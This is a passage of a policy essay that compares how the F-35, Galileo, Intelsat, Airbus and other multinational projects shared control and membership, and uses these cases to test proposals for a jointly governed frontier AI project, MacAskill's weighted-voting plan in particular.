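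The 2006 agreement had no clause for expelling a member. A government could leave, or all of them could end the agreement together (Taylor, 2019, *The F-35 Dispute and Tensions in the U.S.-Turkey Relationship*). A Turkish official told Daily Sabah (2018) that Washington would need the approval of the seven other partners to remove Turkey. But the agreement made every duty subject to each country's own laws, including its export controls, and the American government was the first owner of every aircraft. Washington could therefore stop deliveries to Turkey and exclude it from training and data while Turkey formally remained a member.

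In February 2019 Congress barred the use of public money to deliver the aircraft to Turkey until the State Department had reported on the missile purchase, and on 1 April the Pentagon suspended deliveries. On 6 June the acting defence secretary, Patrick Shanahan, wrote to his Turkish counterpart that Turkish pilots would have to leave the United States by 31 July if the purchase went ahead. Janes reported that the Americans also planned to hold the next meeting of the programme's leaders, and update its governing documents, without Turkey. On 7 June Ellen Lord, the Pentagon official in charge of buying weapons, stressed that all these steps were reversible.

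The first S-400 parts landed near Ankara on 12 July. Five days later the White House announced that Turkey could not stay in the F-35 programme. The Turkish foreign ministry called the decision unilateral and unjustified, but Lord said the other partners agreed with the decision.

Turkey had invested over a billion dollars in the programme. It lost the aircraft it had planned to buy, including several Lockheed Martin had already built for it, and work that Lord valued at more than 9 billion dollars over the life of the programme. In December 2020 the United States also imposed sanctions on Turkey's defence procurement agency.

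Washington also paid, though much less. VOA put the cost of moving the supply chain out of Turkey at 500 to 600 million dollars. Lord had expected to finish the move by March 2020, but Turkish firms made more than 900 of the F-35's parts, and the Pentagon was still buying from them a year later, according to Atalayar's *US removes Turkey from F-35 fighter programme*. In 2023 Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman arranged for the German firm Rheinmetall to build centre fuselages, which Turkish industry had been helping to make.

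Germany made a section of the Eurofighter's fuselage and was able to hold up a British sale to Saudi Arabia for more than five years, while Turkey made 900 parts for the F-35 and barely delayed its own removal from the programme. The outcomes differed because Lockheed Martin had authority over the whole F-35 and could give the drawings for a part to another supplier. Britain had no such right over the German section of the Eurofighter, and its German partner would probably not have given up the work voluntarily.

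The lack of an expulsion clause mattered little. In April 2021 the United States formally told Turkey that the 2006 agreement had ended and that the remaining eight governments had signed a new one without Turkey, according to Duvar English's *US officially notifies Turkey of removal from F-35 program*. This required the other partners' agreement, and they had reason to give it, because any weakness the S-400 found would have been in their aircraft too. In early 2023 American and Turkish officials were still discussing the remaining legal issues.

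Turkey continued work on its own stealth fighter, the Kaan, which first flew in 2024, and then ordered Eurofighters. It also kept asking to rejoin the F-35 program. In June 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio testified that American law barred Turkey's return while it kept the S-400. Brody (2026) welcomed the testimony in *Still a Flight Risk*, a paper from an advocacy group that opposes selling Turkey the F-35. In July President Trump said that he would lift the sanctions and might sell Turkey the aircraft. Hussain (2026) reports in *US plan to allow Turkey back into F-35 jet scheme* that Israel opposed this.

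On 1 December Trump announced that Turkey had agreed to get rid of its Russian S-400 missiles and would get its F-35s. The State Department said that American policy had not changed. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted proof before any sale that the missiles were gone, but as of 3 December nobody had named a country that would take them (Newdick, 2026, *Turkey's F-35 Comeback Bid Still Hinges On Getting Rid Of Russian S-400s*). Even if the sale goes through, Turkey would return as a customer, and neither government has said that Turkish firms would get their contracts back.

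### Could Washington switch off an ally's aircraft?

In early March 2025 the Trump administration suspended military aid and intelligence to Ukraine. Newspapers in Belgium, Switzerland, Germany and Britain then began asking whether the F-35 contained a hidden "kill switch" that would let Washington cut off allied air forces in a similar way.

Officials denied that the F-35 could be disabled remotely. Belgium's chief of defence, General Frederik Vansina, said that the F-35 was not a remote-controlled aircraft and that he had no indication this was possible. The Swiss defence ministry said Switzerland could use its aircraft to defend itself at any time without anyone's consent. On 18 March the American office that runs the programme said "There is no kill switch" and added that well-established agreements guaranteed all operators what they needed, according to Lockheed Martin's *There Is No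 Kill Switch*.

No evidence of such a switch has come to light, and the denials are probably true, but TWZ argues that the United States could ground an ally's fleet simply by ending its support. The ally could keep some aircraft flying for a while on stored parts and parts stripped from other aircraft, but its threat data would go out of date, making the aircraft easier to find and shoot down. Grounding a fleet this way would take weeks or months, whereas foreign users of Anthropic's most advanced models lost access at once in June 2026. The American statement relied on agreements that Turkey had also signed.

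Justin Bronk, an air power analyst at the Royal United Services Institute in London, accepted that the dependence was real but thought that a European air force relying on the United States for targeting, satellite communications and munitions would have worse problems in a war than its F-35 data. He estimated that Britain would need a decade and vast investment to build a credible force without the aircraft. Greg Bagwell, a former senior Royal Air Force officer, called the dependence partly mutual, because BAE Systems earned 42 per cent of its revenue in the United States in 2023 and 26 per cent in Britain. But a company with that much to lose in America gives Britain little leverage.

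The main restraint on Washington is the risk of frightening off its other customers. Canada, which had agreed to buy 88 aircraft for $13 billion, started looking at alternatives that March. By August it had committed money for only 16, though Fortune (2025) reports that Canadian defence officials argued strongly for taking all 88. Most buyers have stayed because no other Western stealth fighter is for sale. Lockheed Martin expects about 600 F-35s to be based in Europe by 2035.

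Some are trying to reduce the risk instead. L3Harris (2026) announced in April that its Canadian arm and Lockheed Martin would set up a depot in Quebec for heavy maintenance that only a handful of sites do now, giving Canada more control over upkeep. The depot would reduce Canada's dependence on foreign workshops but would not address the source code or the mission data.

### Galileo's two signals

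The EU built Galileo because its members did not want to depend on GPS, which the American armed forces run. Galileo began service in December 2016. Its open signal is free, and most new phones use it alongside GPS. The encrypted signal, the Public Regulated Service (PRS), is for governments and the bodies they authorise, such as armed forces, police and emergency services. It is harder to jam or to imitate with a false signal that gives users the wrong position.

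The United States disliked the project at first, partly because the Europeans planned to put the PRS on frequencies that overlapped with a new American military signal. American forces could not have jammed Galileo in a war zone without also jamming their own signal. In 2004 the two sides agreed on signals that avoided the overlap.

The EU owns the satellites and pays for them out of its common budget, so no country holds a share in Galileo. A 2011 decision of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, sets the rules for Galileo's Public Regulated Service. Each member state decides whether to use the service, and those that do must create a national authority that controls who gets a receiver and reports any that go missing. A separate board, on which every member state has a seat, accredits the system's security. It approves satellite launches and ground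 stations, and authorises the firms that make the receivers' security modules, which decrypt the signal. If the system threatened the EU's security, for example because an enemy was using it, the Council could order changes to the service.

A state outside the EU needs two agreements to use Galileo's Public Regulated Service, one on protecting classified information and one on the terms of access. The second may allow its firms to make receivers but never the security modules. Norway and the United States had asked for access by 2018. Norway pays into Galileo and hosts some of its ground stations but has no vote in the Council.

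China was an earlier case. It joined Galileo in 2003 and promised 200 million euros, but lost any real role after the EU took over the system from private investors in 2007 and kept sensitive contracts for European firms. China already had a small navigation system, BeiDou, and expanded it to cover the whole world by 2020. It would probably have done this anyway, just as France would probably have built a rocket without the American conditions on launching Symphonie, but being shut out of Galileo removed a reason to wait.

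### Britain loses the secure service

Britain provided about 12 per cent of Galileo's budget, and its government put its contribution at 1.2 billion pounds. Surrey Satellite Technology, a firm in Guildford, built the navigation equipment for most of the first satellites. The British arm of the software company CGI worked on the encryption for the PRS, and a backup security centre was at Swanwick, near Southampton.

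In January 2018, almost two years after the British voted to leave the EU, the European Commission warned London that it would have to stop sharing Galileo's security details with Britain. The same month, the member states chose Spain as the new site for the backup centre. New contracts let the EU cancel them if the supplier was no longer based in a member state. The British government asked for a delay, but the other governments went ahead that June.

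British ministers argued that Britain remained a close and reliable ally. They warned that losing British firms could delay Galileo by up to three years and cost the EU an extra billion euros. The Commission answered that the rules treated every non-member alike and that Britain had helped write them. Britain could negotiate access to the encrypted signal, as Norway and the United States were doing, but it could not design the security modules or sit on the board that accredited the system.

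So Britain could probably have had the signal, but the government decided that its armed forces should not rely on one whose security it could not inspect. In August 2018 it set aside £92 million to plan a British system, and on 30 November Theresa May announced that the armed forces would not use Galileo. The science minister, Sam Gyimah, resigned the same day, partly because he took the Galileo talks as a sign of how little influence Britain would have over the EU after leaving.

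Cost estimates for a British system ranged from 3 to 5 billion pounds. In September 2020 the government abandoned the project and began looking for cheaper ways to get reliable positioning and timing. Two months earlier it had agreed to invest 500 million dollars in OneWeb, a bankrupt satellite internet company, which some ministers hoped might one day provide navigation too. OneWeb merged in 2023 with Eutelsat, the operator that European telephone authorities founded during the Intelsat era.

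The December 2020 trade agreement between Britain and the EU left Britain out of Galileo's secure work and the PRS, and Britain has stayed outside since. It got none of its 1.2 billion pounds back, because the satellites belong to the EU. In 2021 the EU ordered the next generation of satellites from manufacturers in Italy and Germany. That June, British airports also lost a companion service that corrects satellite signals accurately enough to guide landing aircraft, after the government judged the EU's price too high.

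British phones still receive the open signal. The armed forces use the encrypted GPS signal, which the United States shares with its allies. Britain has planned ground-based radio and timing systems to reduce its reliance on satellites. If it changed its mind about the PRS, it would already have one of the two agreements it needs, the one on classified information that it signed alongside the trade deal.

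### Why the ranks attracted members, and what they were worth

Offering different levels of access made it easy for many countries to join. Eight countries joined the F-35 program, and some twenty have now signed up for the aircraft. If the Pentagon had offered only full partnership, it would have had to give Denmark and Turkey the same influence as Britain or leave them out. The EU could offer Galileo's open signal to the whole world because it kept the sensitive signal separate. Intelsat in 1964, by contrast, had to settle votes, money and contracts for all its members in one bargain.

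Neither programme gave members lasting rights in return for their money. Turkey's billion dollars and Britain's 1.2 billion pounds went into assets that someone else owned. Once the two countries were out, both programmes found other suppliers, with some delay in Turkey's case.

Turkey lost its place in the F-35 programme after American officials decided in a few months that it was a danger, and an American president may reverse that decision just as quickly. Britain lost its place in Galileo through its own vote to leave the EU, under general rules it had known about since 2011. Rules like these protect members better. Each EU government has a seat on the board that accredits Galileo, and the Commission cannot drop a member over a quarrel. But such rules also leave little room for exceptions, and nobody had to show that Britain had become less trustworthy.

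An F-35 partner has a seat in the programme's meetings but no say over the American export laws that determine what it receives. It has the most bargaining power before it signs. Britain got its assurances in 2006, before signing, and had little left to threaten with in 2009. Concessions are also more useful if the partner can use them without American help. Drayson obtained promises about how the Americans would behave, while Israel obtained its own software and a maintenance depot on its own territory, which it could keep using during a quarrel with Washington, at least until the spare parts ran out.

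## Proposals for a jointly governed frontier AI project

The F-35 partners had their best chance of winning concessions before they signed. The United States and its allies have not signed an agreement to develop frontier AI jointly, so the terms of a joint project are still open. Several writers have proposed terms since 2023, and they disagree most about who should be able to block a decision.

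| Proposal | Members | Who decides | Who holds the technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multinational AGI Consortium (2023) | States that also ban rival projects | The member states jointly | One secure institution |
| US-led allied partnership (2024) | The United States, allied democracies and companies | Washington, after consulting the others | Data centres in the United States |
| Airbus for AI (2025) | Middle powers | Left open | National laboratories and firms |
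| Open global investment (2025) | Anyone who buys shares | The company and its host state | The company |
| Intelsat for AGI (2026) | Nine founders, and others who buy in | Weighted voting, with 52 per cent for the United States | Divided among the founders |

### The case for copying Intelsat

In a 2025 Forethought paper on Intelsat, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill argue that it proved several states can build a commercially and strategically important technology together, and that a state able to build it alone can still gain from having partners. Drawing on the 1964 talks, they recommend that the leading state negotiate with a few allies, sign an interim treaty quickly, and give the allies a say over the most important decisions. They add that a project's founders can choose which version of a technology gets built. Intelsat's founders chose satellites that poor countries could afford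 to use, and an AI project could pay for safe applications and prohibit dangerous ones.

Hadshar and MacAskill do not claim that states should build AGI together or that Intelsat is clearly a better model than CERN. They list four differences between satellites and AGI but think none of them invalidates the comparison.

The first is the size of the market. They put today's satellite communications market at about 23 billion dollars and the AI market at more than 600 billion. Even a small share of the AI market would be valuable, so allies might accept terms that favour the United States. But the larger market also gives the United States more to lose by sharing.

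AGI would also matter much more to armed forces than Intelsat's satellites did. Intelsat mostly avoided military complications because the American military had its own satellites, though Intelsat still had trouble getting technical information about military systems past American export rules. Military and civilian uses are harder to separate in a general-purpose AI model, because the same model can find faults in a bank's software and in an enemy's. Hadshar and MacAskill suggest a small group of founders with full access to the technology and a larger group with less.

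Governments were also more involved in satellites than they are in AI. The American government had developed much of the early satellite technology and had a monopoly on launchers, whereas private companies now own the leading AI models and almost all the chips. To run a joint AI project, governments would have to hire experts quickly or buy in expertise.

Finally, the United States depends on its allies more than it did in 1964, when it needed their ground stations and their votes on radio frequencies. It now needs machines from the Dutch firm ASML and chips from Taiwan's TSMC. This gives the allies better alternatives to a deal, which should win them better terms. It could also slow the talks, since the Europeans settled quickly in 1964 partly because they had so little to bargain with.

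Another difference seems more serious than these, though Hadshar and MacAskill mention it only in passing. In 1964 everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so the United States got early control in exchange for promising to renegotiate. If AI systems help to build better AI systems, the leader's advantage may grow instead. The United States would then have less reason to make such a promise, and its partners would have less to gain from one.

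### Nine founders and a hundred shares

In January 2026 MacAskill turned the idea into a plan with a draft treaty in the Forethought note that suggested a double majority. He called it work in progress and almost certainly wrong in its details, but it is the only one of these proposals with a voting system precise enough to test.

The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip supply chain. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. He leaves China out because he assumes the United States would refuse to include it. Both could join as ordinary members.

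Members would own the project in proportion to what they invested. The United States would have 52 per cent and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to all countries "in good standing", meaning those that had not trained a large model without permission or attacked a member. Half of that share would be divided equally among the countries and half by population. Governments, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages, as the project needed money for larger models. Only countries could vote.

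The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the technical work, and would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. Members would agree not to train any model using more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations unless the project approved. MacAskill wants the project to have a monopoly, at least for a time, because a developer with no close rivals could pause without losing its lead if something looked dangerous. Only countries in good standing could buy access to the models or trade in AI products.

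Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority of votes. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Major decisions include choosing the company that builds the AI, setting limits on the values the AI is trained to follow, deploying a model, releasing its weights, and changing the treaty.

MacAskill adds physical protections because he worries that the United States might seize the project once it had AGI. Half of the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and every founder's leader would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. The project would encrypt the weights, give each founder a part, and decrypt them only if two-thirds of the founders agreed.

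MacAskill's proposed treaty would be interim, like Intelsat's first. Permanent arrangements would have to follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first, and an expert committee could decide whether AGI had arrived. Intelsat's founders waited less than five years for their conference on permanent arrangements, while the founders of MacAskill's project could wait almost twenty. By the time talks began, one member might already be much stronger than the rest.

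### Testing the votes

The United States would win every ordinary vote alone, as it did in Intelsat's first years. With 52 per cent of the shares, it would be constrained by the two-thirds requirement for major decisions only if enough of the other shares carried votes. The table shows what happens if companies or countries buy all 23 per cent of the shares on sale, with and without voting rights for the 10 per cent reserved for countries in good standing.

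| Who buys the 23 per cent | Does the reserved 10 per cent vote? | Total votes | American share (%) | Extra votes the United States needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | No | 67 | 77.6 | None |
| Companies | Yes | 77 | 67.5 | None |
| Countries | No | 90 | 57.8 | 8 |
| Countries | Yes | 100 | 52.0 | 14.7 |

The United States can pass the two-thirds test alone when there are 78 votes or fewer, because its 52 votes are two-thirds of 78. Countries outside the founding group would have to buy more than 1 per cent of the project before the United States needed another member's votes, or more than 11 per cent if the reserved shares don't vote. The first row also describes the project on its opening day, before anyone has bought the shares on sale, unless the treaty gives unsold shares a vote.

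The draft treaty invites companies worth more than a trillion dollars to buy shares, which no country can then vote. Most of these companies are American, so they could strengthen their own government's position without casting a vote, by buying shares that other countries could otherwise have voted. Intelsat's 1964 treaty avoided this problem by requiring a margin on top of the largest member's votes, so that changes in ownership could never let that member win alone.

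In MacAskill's design, the allies' protection therefore comes almost entirely from the second test, which requires approval from two-thirds of the nine founders. Any four founders can block a major decision, even if they are Canada, Australia, the Netherlands and New Zealand, which together hold only a few per cent of the votes. To pass one, the United States would need the support of five of the other eight.

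But this test appears only in the main text of the note. The draft treaty in the appendix requires two-thirds of the votes and does not mention the founders. If governments signed the appendix as written and companies bought the shares on sale, the United States could choose the contractor, release the weights and amend the treaty without the support of any ally. MacAskill probably meant to include both tests, since he wants meaningful limits on American power over major decisions, and the omission would be easy to correct.

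The United States would keep a veto in every case, because the other members could never hold more than 48 per cent of the votes.

### What the draft leaves open

MacAskill does not settle whether the reserved shares carry votes. His draft ties votes to equity, which suggests they do, but he lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and countries in good standing need not be members. Seats on the governing board would go only to countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment. Even India, with the largest population, would receive only about 0.9 per cent of the project if every country were in good standing, and it would receive that share without investing anything.

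He also does not divide the 15 per cent among the eight smaller founders. If they split it in proportion to their economies, New Zealand would get roughly 0.2 per cent. It would then have no seat on the board, yet its agreement would count for as much as Germany's in the founders' test.

The costs are unclear too. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost about a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. If countries in good standing received their 10% share free, the other owners would pay for it. On a trillion-dollar budget, the United States would then pay about $578 billion, the other founders together $167 billion, and outside buyers $256 billion. Few of the smaller founders have ever spent close to their part of that on a single project.

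The list of major decisions also covers deploying a model but not the price of using it, although the United States could not set Intelsat's prices alone. It omits the project's powers to change the limit of 10<sup>27</sup> operations and to approve exceptions to it. Unless members treated these powers as matters of enforcement, which is on the list, the United States could decide alone who was allowed to train a frontier model outside the project, including whether its own companies could.

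Another problem is that the switches and the divided weights distribute power differently from the votes. MacAskill does not say whether one founder could shut down a data centre alone or several would have to act together. If one could, New Zealand would have more power to stop the project than to influence it. Six founders could decrypt the weights without the United States, even though the United States could block a decision to release them. The United States would presumably ask for a veto over decryption too.

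### Why Washington might agree, and why it might not

MacAskill gives several reasons for the United States to join. Allies would share the cost, and their researchers might be more willing to help. The project could also get first claim on the most advanced chips and persuade the countries that make them not to supply rivals. He also lists threats the allies could make, such as withholding chip-making equipment, closing their markets to American AI, or building a rival of their own.

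He admits that most of these threats look unlikely now. He thinks governments would behave differently if they believed AGI was close and feared losing all influence over it, and that threats can be less credible when the demands are mild. But if the United States believed the same thing, it would also place more value on controlling AGI alone, and he does not show which effect would be stronger.

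A more general objection to putting all frontier development in one project is that it could reduce innovation and lead to abuse of concentrated power. Forethought lists both disadvantages in its own comparison with regulated private companies, and MacAskill favours a joint project only tentatively. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman take the opposite view, arguing that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. OpenAI has an interest in staying independent, though the argument does not depend on that.

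### An allied partnership that Washington runs

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, expects the United States to refuse any arrangement in which allies could outvote or delay it. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, he considers unanimity, one vote for each state, and votes weighted by contribution, and concludes that all of them risk deadlock or the United States being outvoted. Under his proposal, the American government would make the decisions, and would notify and consult its allies and the companies. The allies could object, or withdraw if they disagreed strongly enough.

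Belfield proposes a project modelled on the F-35 programme. The data centres would be in the United States and protected by its security agencies. A lead contractor would work with firms from several countries. The members would first promise to buy the next generation of AI chips, then build a pilot data centre and train one model. If that worked, they would build larger data centres, bring in the remaining private and national projects, and finally negotiate with rival states.

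Belfield proposes two ways to share the results. Users in member countries could reach the model over the internet, which would keep the weights safer. Or the project could send the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each country, which would adapt the model and offer it to local users. Belfield compares the second option to a uranium plant that supplies fuel to power stations under inspection. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a power station uses up its fuel, while a licensee could copy the weights any number of times and keep them after its licence ended.

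Belfield ranks his proposed partnership against private companies and a purely American project on seven qualities. He puts it first on five, including legitimacy and safety, second on security, and last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgments, offered as a contribution to a debate.

Belfield relies a good deal on the allies' right to leave. But an ally that withdrew would leave its money and the data centres behind, as Turkey did when it lost its place in the F-35 programme. Belfield thinks the allies might gain some influence at the start by threatening to put their chips, energy and researchers into a project without the Americans. He also recognises that this threat is weakened by Japan and South Korea's dependence on the United States for their defence.

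MacAskill would object for a different reason. He wants a joint project mainly to prevent any one country from controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Belfield's version spreads the cost among several countries but leaves the decisions to the United States. Belfield expects consultation to make a reckless decision less likely, because the Americans would have to explain themselves and share evidence. That could well be true in ordinary years, but in the situation MacAskill fears, the allies would have no way to stop such a decision.

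### A company for the middle powers

In a policy brief, Joshua Tan, Brandon Jackson, Robin Berjon and Diane Coyle propose a project that would not need American consent. Countries such as Canada, France, Germany, Japan and Britain would each nominate one institution, which could be a company like France's Mistral or a public laboratory like Japan's RIKEN. Together these institutions would form a Public AI Company that trains general models, pools compute and sells a single product. The national institutions would then adapt the models to local languages and run them in their own data centres.

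The division resembles the one between Airbus and the airlines that fly its aircraft, except that each national AI company would own the version it adapted. A Spanish company could keep running its version after a quarrel with its partners, whereas an airline in a similar quarrel would have its aircraft but no right to redesign it.

The brief does not allocate votes or shares. Tan and colleagues propose starting with four laboratories and letting them choose between a merger, a cooperative and a looser federation. They oppose permanent national quotas and want milestones and a plan for closing the company if it misses them. Both positions differ from the Airbus of the 1970s, in which France and Germany insisted on equal shares and the partners could stop the programme only unanimously. The changes would make it easier to drop a bad product, but would also remove some of what kept Airbus together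 through years without orders.

They propose starting small, with a basic product that they estimate ten people could build from existing open models in three months, using about 150,000 dollars' worth of compute. They argue against starting with a 2-billion-dollar frontier model, because good open models already exist and few people in these countries use them. In France, Mistral's chatbot had less than 4 per cent of the market in mid-2025.

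The main objection to these proposals is scale. *Middle power AI agency* (Brookings, 2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI capabilities alone, but that together these countries can keep meaningful control over the technology they use, a more modest aim than competing at the frontier. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is more hopeful, judging that existing and planned compute in Europe and similar countries would probably be enough to produce frontier models within a few years. It also notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count covers people who were born in Canada, for example, but work in California, and a joint project would still have to recruit them. The Initiative concedes that keeping up with the frontier, which is the most expensive part, would probably take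 much more investment.

Politics is the other obstacle. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht argues that governments would have to fund the project together, because private capital markets in middle powers are too shallow and no single government could afford it. He expects the United States to use trade, security and AI policy to put pressure on the project, and thinks only a committed group of countries could resist. He knows that some readers will take his requirements as proof that the project is impossible. Airbus faced American trade complaints only after it was selling aircraft, and Boeing could not cut off its supply of aluminium. A middle-power AI company would be more exposed, because it would need American-designed chips from the start.

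### Shares without a treaty, and a monopoly with one

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2025 that states might not need a joint project. Under his "open global investment" model, private companies would develop AGI under their host state's laws and sell shares to investors anywhere, including foreign governments and pension funds. No government would have to spend anything, and the companies would have little reason to resist. Bostrom also likes that a dangerous step would need the consent of both the company and the host government, whereas a state-run project would need only the government's.

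Shares would give foreign countries part of the profits and, where the shares carry votes, some influence over the company, but no influence over the host state. A foreign pension fund that owned a tenth of Anthropic could not have prevented the American government from making the company cut off foreign users in June 2026. Partners in early Intelsat had a similar difficulty with Comsat, but they at least had votes on the committee that supervised it.

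Other critics objected that the model would reward founders and early investors who had made the world less safe by starting the race to AGI. Bostrom replied that the host state could tax very large gains. The revenue would go to the host state's treasury, so the tax would answer the objection only within that state unless it chose to share the money.

Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed the other extreme in 2023, a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would enforce a worldwide ban on all other advanced projects, leave narrower AI alone, and share the benefits fairly. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis set aside the question of whether such a ban was politically possible.

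Under a worldwide agreement to have a single AI developer, a state that doubted the others' compliance would have a strong reason to continue its own work in secret, and the developer would have nobody to correct its mistakes. Later proposals keep parts of this idea without requiring worldwide agreement. Belfield would bring remaining projects into his partnership only after a successful pilot, and MacAskill would offer outsiders trade and a share of the profits in return for staying below a limit on AI development.

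### What exists in December 2026

No group of states is building the most capable AI together, under any of these designs. The existing efforts are an open-source experiment, several calls for common safety standards, and a European research laboratory that has not yet opened.

Project Tapestry is an experiment run by the AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations. AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* describes a shared base model that partners in many countries train without pooling their data. Each partner trains the model on its own computers and sends back only the changed weights. A central team merges these into a better base model, and every partner can make and keep its own version. AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* (2026) quotes one organiser, Christopher Nguyễn, who wants to protect partners "through the architecture and not just policy", so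 that nobody can take the model away from them.

By 1 September 2026, sites in India, Australia and the United States had trained models this way. With total training held constant, halving the number of merges made the result about a third worse. The Indian site had more GPUs than the Australian one, finished its data first, and took in only a couple of its partner's updates. A partner with less compute could therefore have less influence, even without weighted voting, because its work arrives too late to be used.

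Tapestry's partners are mostly universities, companies and non-profits. The closest thing to a state commitment comes from BharatGen, a publicly funded Indian programme that agreed in June to anchor India's part, according to the AI Alliance. The organisers planned a small first model for the end of 2026 and intend to attempt a frontier-scale one from summer 2027 if they can find enough compute, data and money. In September they were still setting up the project's governance and legal form.

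In September, OpenAI proposed rules for separate projects. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for shared measurements, common procedures for reporting incidents, and American leadership. The proposal came just before a United Nations meeting, after several industry leaders had asked for a coordinated slowdown (Reuters, *OpenAI Calls For US To Take Lead in Global Efforts*, 2026). Washington was also exploring coordination with China, possibly including a hotline (Ruberry, *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*, 2026). A coalition of this kind would leave each company with its own weights and compute, as would the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning that month. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, compares that body to FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate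 themselves.

Governments have mostly asked for oversight too. In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and raised the possibility of an international body to oversee it, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The United States has formed a consortium called Pax Silica and announced new AI initiatives for it in June (Combs, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026). Its partners cooperate on AI and the supply of chips, but they do not jointly own a model. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urges Britain to lead cooperation among the middle powers, which suggests that no country leads it yet.

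Companies have gone a little further in cooperating across borders. *Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers* (Goldman, 2026) describes an April deal between Canada's Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha. Firms like these could become the national institutions in an Airbus for AI, though a deal between two companies gives neither government a vote.

The European Future AI Initiative, which seven states and the Commission launched on 2 December, comes closest to a joint frontier project. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that it will work on frontier models to reduce Europe's reliance on American and Chinese suppliers, and should start operating in the second quarter of 2027. It probably grew out of a Franco-German plan that the governments had meant to launch in early 2026, according to the think tank CFG's *Frontier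 AI Initiative*. In *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in February that the planners wanted a non-profit laboratory for research that companies were not yet ready to sell, and hoped it would produce new firms. If that is still the aim, the governments will need to decide who owns what those firms take from the laboratory.

The laboratory's resources are small by frontier standards. At the price Tan and colleagues use, about $1.50 per GPU-hour, the 100 million GPU-hours a year that the states have promised would be worth $750 million over five years. With the 800 million euros from private partners, the laboratory would have roughly enough for one of the $2 billion models that Tan and colleagues thought too expensive to start with.

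## Whether such a design would hold for frontier AI

Governments have already tried most of the arrangements in the AI proposals, from an American majority to equal thirds.

| Project | Largest member's share | How members decided | Who controlled the technology | Who could use the product | Leaving | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, 1964–73 | United States, 61% | By quota, with 12.5 votes beyond the largest member's on major matters | Comsat | Countries with approved ground stations | Three months' notice, no right to a refund | Members replaced the treaty |
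| Intelsat, 1973–2001 | Votes capped at 40% | Two-thirds of the votes and four Governors, or all but three Governors | Comsat until 1979, then Intelsat's staff | All customers, at one price for each type of use | With a share of the net assets | Became a private company |
| Ariane, from 1973 | France, 62.5% | One vote per state, with budgets also weighted by payment | CNES | Members, and outsiders if two-thirds agreed | Only after a 35% cost overrun | Took over half the commercial market |
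| Airbus partnership, 1970–2001 | France and West Germany, 50% each, later 37.9% | A managing director for daily business, unanimity to stop | Each firm, for its own sections | Any airline | No procedure | Became a single company |
| Eurofighter | Britain and Germany, 33% each at first | Unanimously | Each firm, for its own parts | Each government could stop the others' exports | Binding orders from 1998 | Years late, still in service |
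| FCAS fighter, 2017–26 | One-third each | By agreement at every stage | Dassault, within limits | Never built | Free between stages | Abandoned |
| F-35 | United States, about 86% of development | Washington, after consulting partners | Lockheed Martin and the American government | Buyers, under American export law | Free, but Washington also removed Turkey | In production |
| Galileo | No shares, since the EU owns it | Under EU law | The EU | Everyone for the open signal, approved governments for the encrypted one | By leaving the EU, with no refund | Britain lost the secure service |

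Control of the technology mattered more than votes. Comsat, CNES and Lockheed Martin could each decide what to build and which firms would build it, and each delivered a working system. The Eurofighter's partners had nobody in overall charge and delivered years late. Airbus fits this pattern less well, since each partner controlled its own section of the aircraft and they still built airliners that sold. But Airbus also had engineers in Toulouse who coordinated the design, and customers who could refuse to buy a bad airliner.

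Members who left seldom recovered their money, and few arrangements survived unchanged once a member could do nearly as well alone. Unlike in frontier AI, nobody in these projects could leave with the product. A departing member kept its engineers' skills but needed years and a great deal of money to turn them into a rival aircraft or rocket.

### What keeps a member in

A member will stay in a project while it expects more from continued cooperation than from leaving or seizing the assets. Game theorists express this condition with three quantities. G is the one-time gain from breaking the bargain, for example by taking over the data centres on the member's territory. The yearly benefit, b, is how much better off the member is each year with the project than without it. The discount factor, d, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the member values a benefit next year relative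 to the same benefit today.

Suppose the others stop cooperating for good with any member that breaks the bargain. That member gains G now and loses b every year from next year on. Next year's b is worth bd today, the following year's is worth bd², and the whole series adds up to bd/(1 − d). The member therefore stays if

bd/(1 − d) ≥ G.

If the project is worth $10 billion a year to a member, the largest prize it will resist depends heavily on d:

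| Discount factor d | Largest prize the member resists (billion dollars) |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 190 |
| 0.90 | 90 |
| 0.80 | 40 |
| 0.50 | 10 |

If the prize is a trillion dollars, d has to be at least 0.99, so the member must care almost as much about next year as about this one.

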